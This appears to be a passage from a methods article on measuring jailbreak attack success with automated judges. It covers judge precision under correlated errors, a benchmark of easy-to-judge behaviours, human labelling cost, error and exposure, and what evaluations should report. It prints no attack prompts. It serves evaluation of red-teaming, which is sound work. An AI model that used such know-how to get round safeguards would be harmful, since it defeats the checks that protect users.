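At the audit's 22% precision, the chance that at least one positive is correct would be 71% for five positives and 92% for ten if the judge's mistakes were independent. But a judge's mistakes tend to cluster, and positives on one behaviour come from the same request and target, and often from similar prompts. All ten positives can therefore be the same mistake, such as ten translations of the request back into English.

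The table compares independent errors with two cases of correlated errors, all with an average precision of 22%. In the middle column, precision varies between behaviours under a beta-binomial model, with a correlation of 0.5 between two positives on the same behaviour. In the last column, a behaviour's positives are either all harmful or all false.

| Positives collected | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
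|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 5 | 71% | 42% | 22% |
| 10 | 92% | 50% | 22% |

Even with independent errors, someone has to read the replies to find the harmful one. Researchers could instead automate the decision by counting a behaviour as a success only after the judge has flagged five replies. With a 1% false positive rate and 100 tries, this would cut the chance of a false success from 63% to 0.3%. At 1,000 tries, the chance would rise to 97%. If the judge wrongly flagged 10% of the replies to one particular request, the chance of a false success on that request would be 98% after only 100 tries. The rule would also discard most behaviours on which the target complies only once in a hundred tries.

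The advice is most useful for choosing which positives people read. Reading one positive from each of several separate runs with different prompts gives more information than reading ten from a search that kept refining the same prompt.

### Keeping only the behaviours that are easy to judge

Schwinn and colleagues also propose avoiding the behaviours that judges get wrong. Their benchmark, ReliableBench, consists of the 41 behaviours mentioned earlier, on which judges average 70% accuracy. If every behaviour counts equally and accuracy on the full set is 57%, accuracy on the 59 discarded behaviours is about 48%, slightly worse than guessing.

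Schwinn and colleagues used the same labels to choose these behaviours and to measure accuracy on them, so part of the improvement is probably luck. The balanced set had about 27 labelled replies per behaviour. If all 100 behaviours were equally difficult, choosing the best 41 would still raise the measured accuracy to between 62% and 66%, depending on how much the judges' mistakes overlap.

Even at 70% accuracy, the judges get three in ten of these replies wrong, so ReliableBench still needs human checks. Its score also excludes the discarded requests, so it would not reflect an attack that did unusually well on them or a defence that failed mainly there. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence. If so, a benchmark of easy-to-judge cases would give developers little reason to reduce the subtler harms.

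The 41 behaviours are useful for cheap tests during development. For a published result, it would be better to keep all 100 and have people label the final positives on the other 59. At the price Souly and colleagues paid, the labelling would cost at most about $110 for each attack and target.

### Labeller error, cost and exposure

Human labellers also make mistakes, sometimes the same ones as judges. Gao had two people label 80 replies that kept harmful text intact but added harmless text around it. They agreed on 75. In two of the five disagreements, a polite refusal at the start had misled one of the labellers. Nearly all the correct labels were "harmful", which makes Cohen's kappa uninformative, so Gao reports the raw agreement instead. Kappa can be uninformative for the same reason in a spot check of a very precise judge.

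Disagreements between human reviewers and the judge are worth rechecking before they are used to correct a success rate. For example, Timm and colleagues overturned all five of the judge's apparent misses on GPT-5.5 in a blind review.

Random labelling errors matter less than sampling error in a small check. If labellers are wrong 5% of the time in each direction, an observed precision of 70% corresponds to a true precision of 72%. A consistent error is more serious, because collecting more labels doesn't reduce it. For example, labellers without expert knowledge may accept invented chemistry every time they see it. MLCommons also found that encoded, transformed and narrative replies are harder for both people and models to judge.

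Collecting five labels for each of 50 replies would cost about $92 at Souly and colleagues' price. Doing this for each of the 20 combinations of attack and target in *A Coin Flip for Safety* would cost about $1,840, and expert labels would cost more.

With a small budget for human labels, it may be better to estimate the success rate directly from those labels than to use them to measure a judge's error rates. For a judge that is equally accurate on positive and negative cases, Lee and colleagues' formula implies that the Rogan-Gladen estimate can be more precise than direct labeling with the same number of labels only if this accuracy is above about 85%. At 90%, it is more precise only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) similarly concludes that, in tests of whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit, the judge helps only if its quality exceeds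 a threshold.

Labelling also exposes people to disturbing or dangerous material. Gao told the labellers in advance what they would read, and they could stop at any time. Nguyen and colleagues want researchers to document in their papers how they protected reviewers from unnecessary exposure. A random sample reduces both exposure and cost, since two people reading 50 replies see far less than a team that reads every reply a judge has flagged.

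### What to report

Nguyen and colleagues and Fiedler both provide longer lists of what an evaluation should disclose. For an attack that uses a judge during its search, the essential items are:

- each judge's version, instructions and cutoff, and whether it gave feedback, selected candidates, stopped the search or produced the final score
- the search budget per behaviour, and how many tries the attack actually used
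- the stopping rule, and how the attack chose the reply that counted
- precision for each attack and target, with the sample size, the confidence interval and the labelling criterion
- the raw and corrected ASR side by side, with the method of correction and whether it accounts for missed successes
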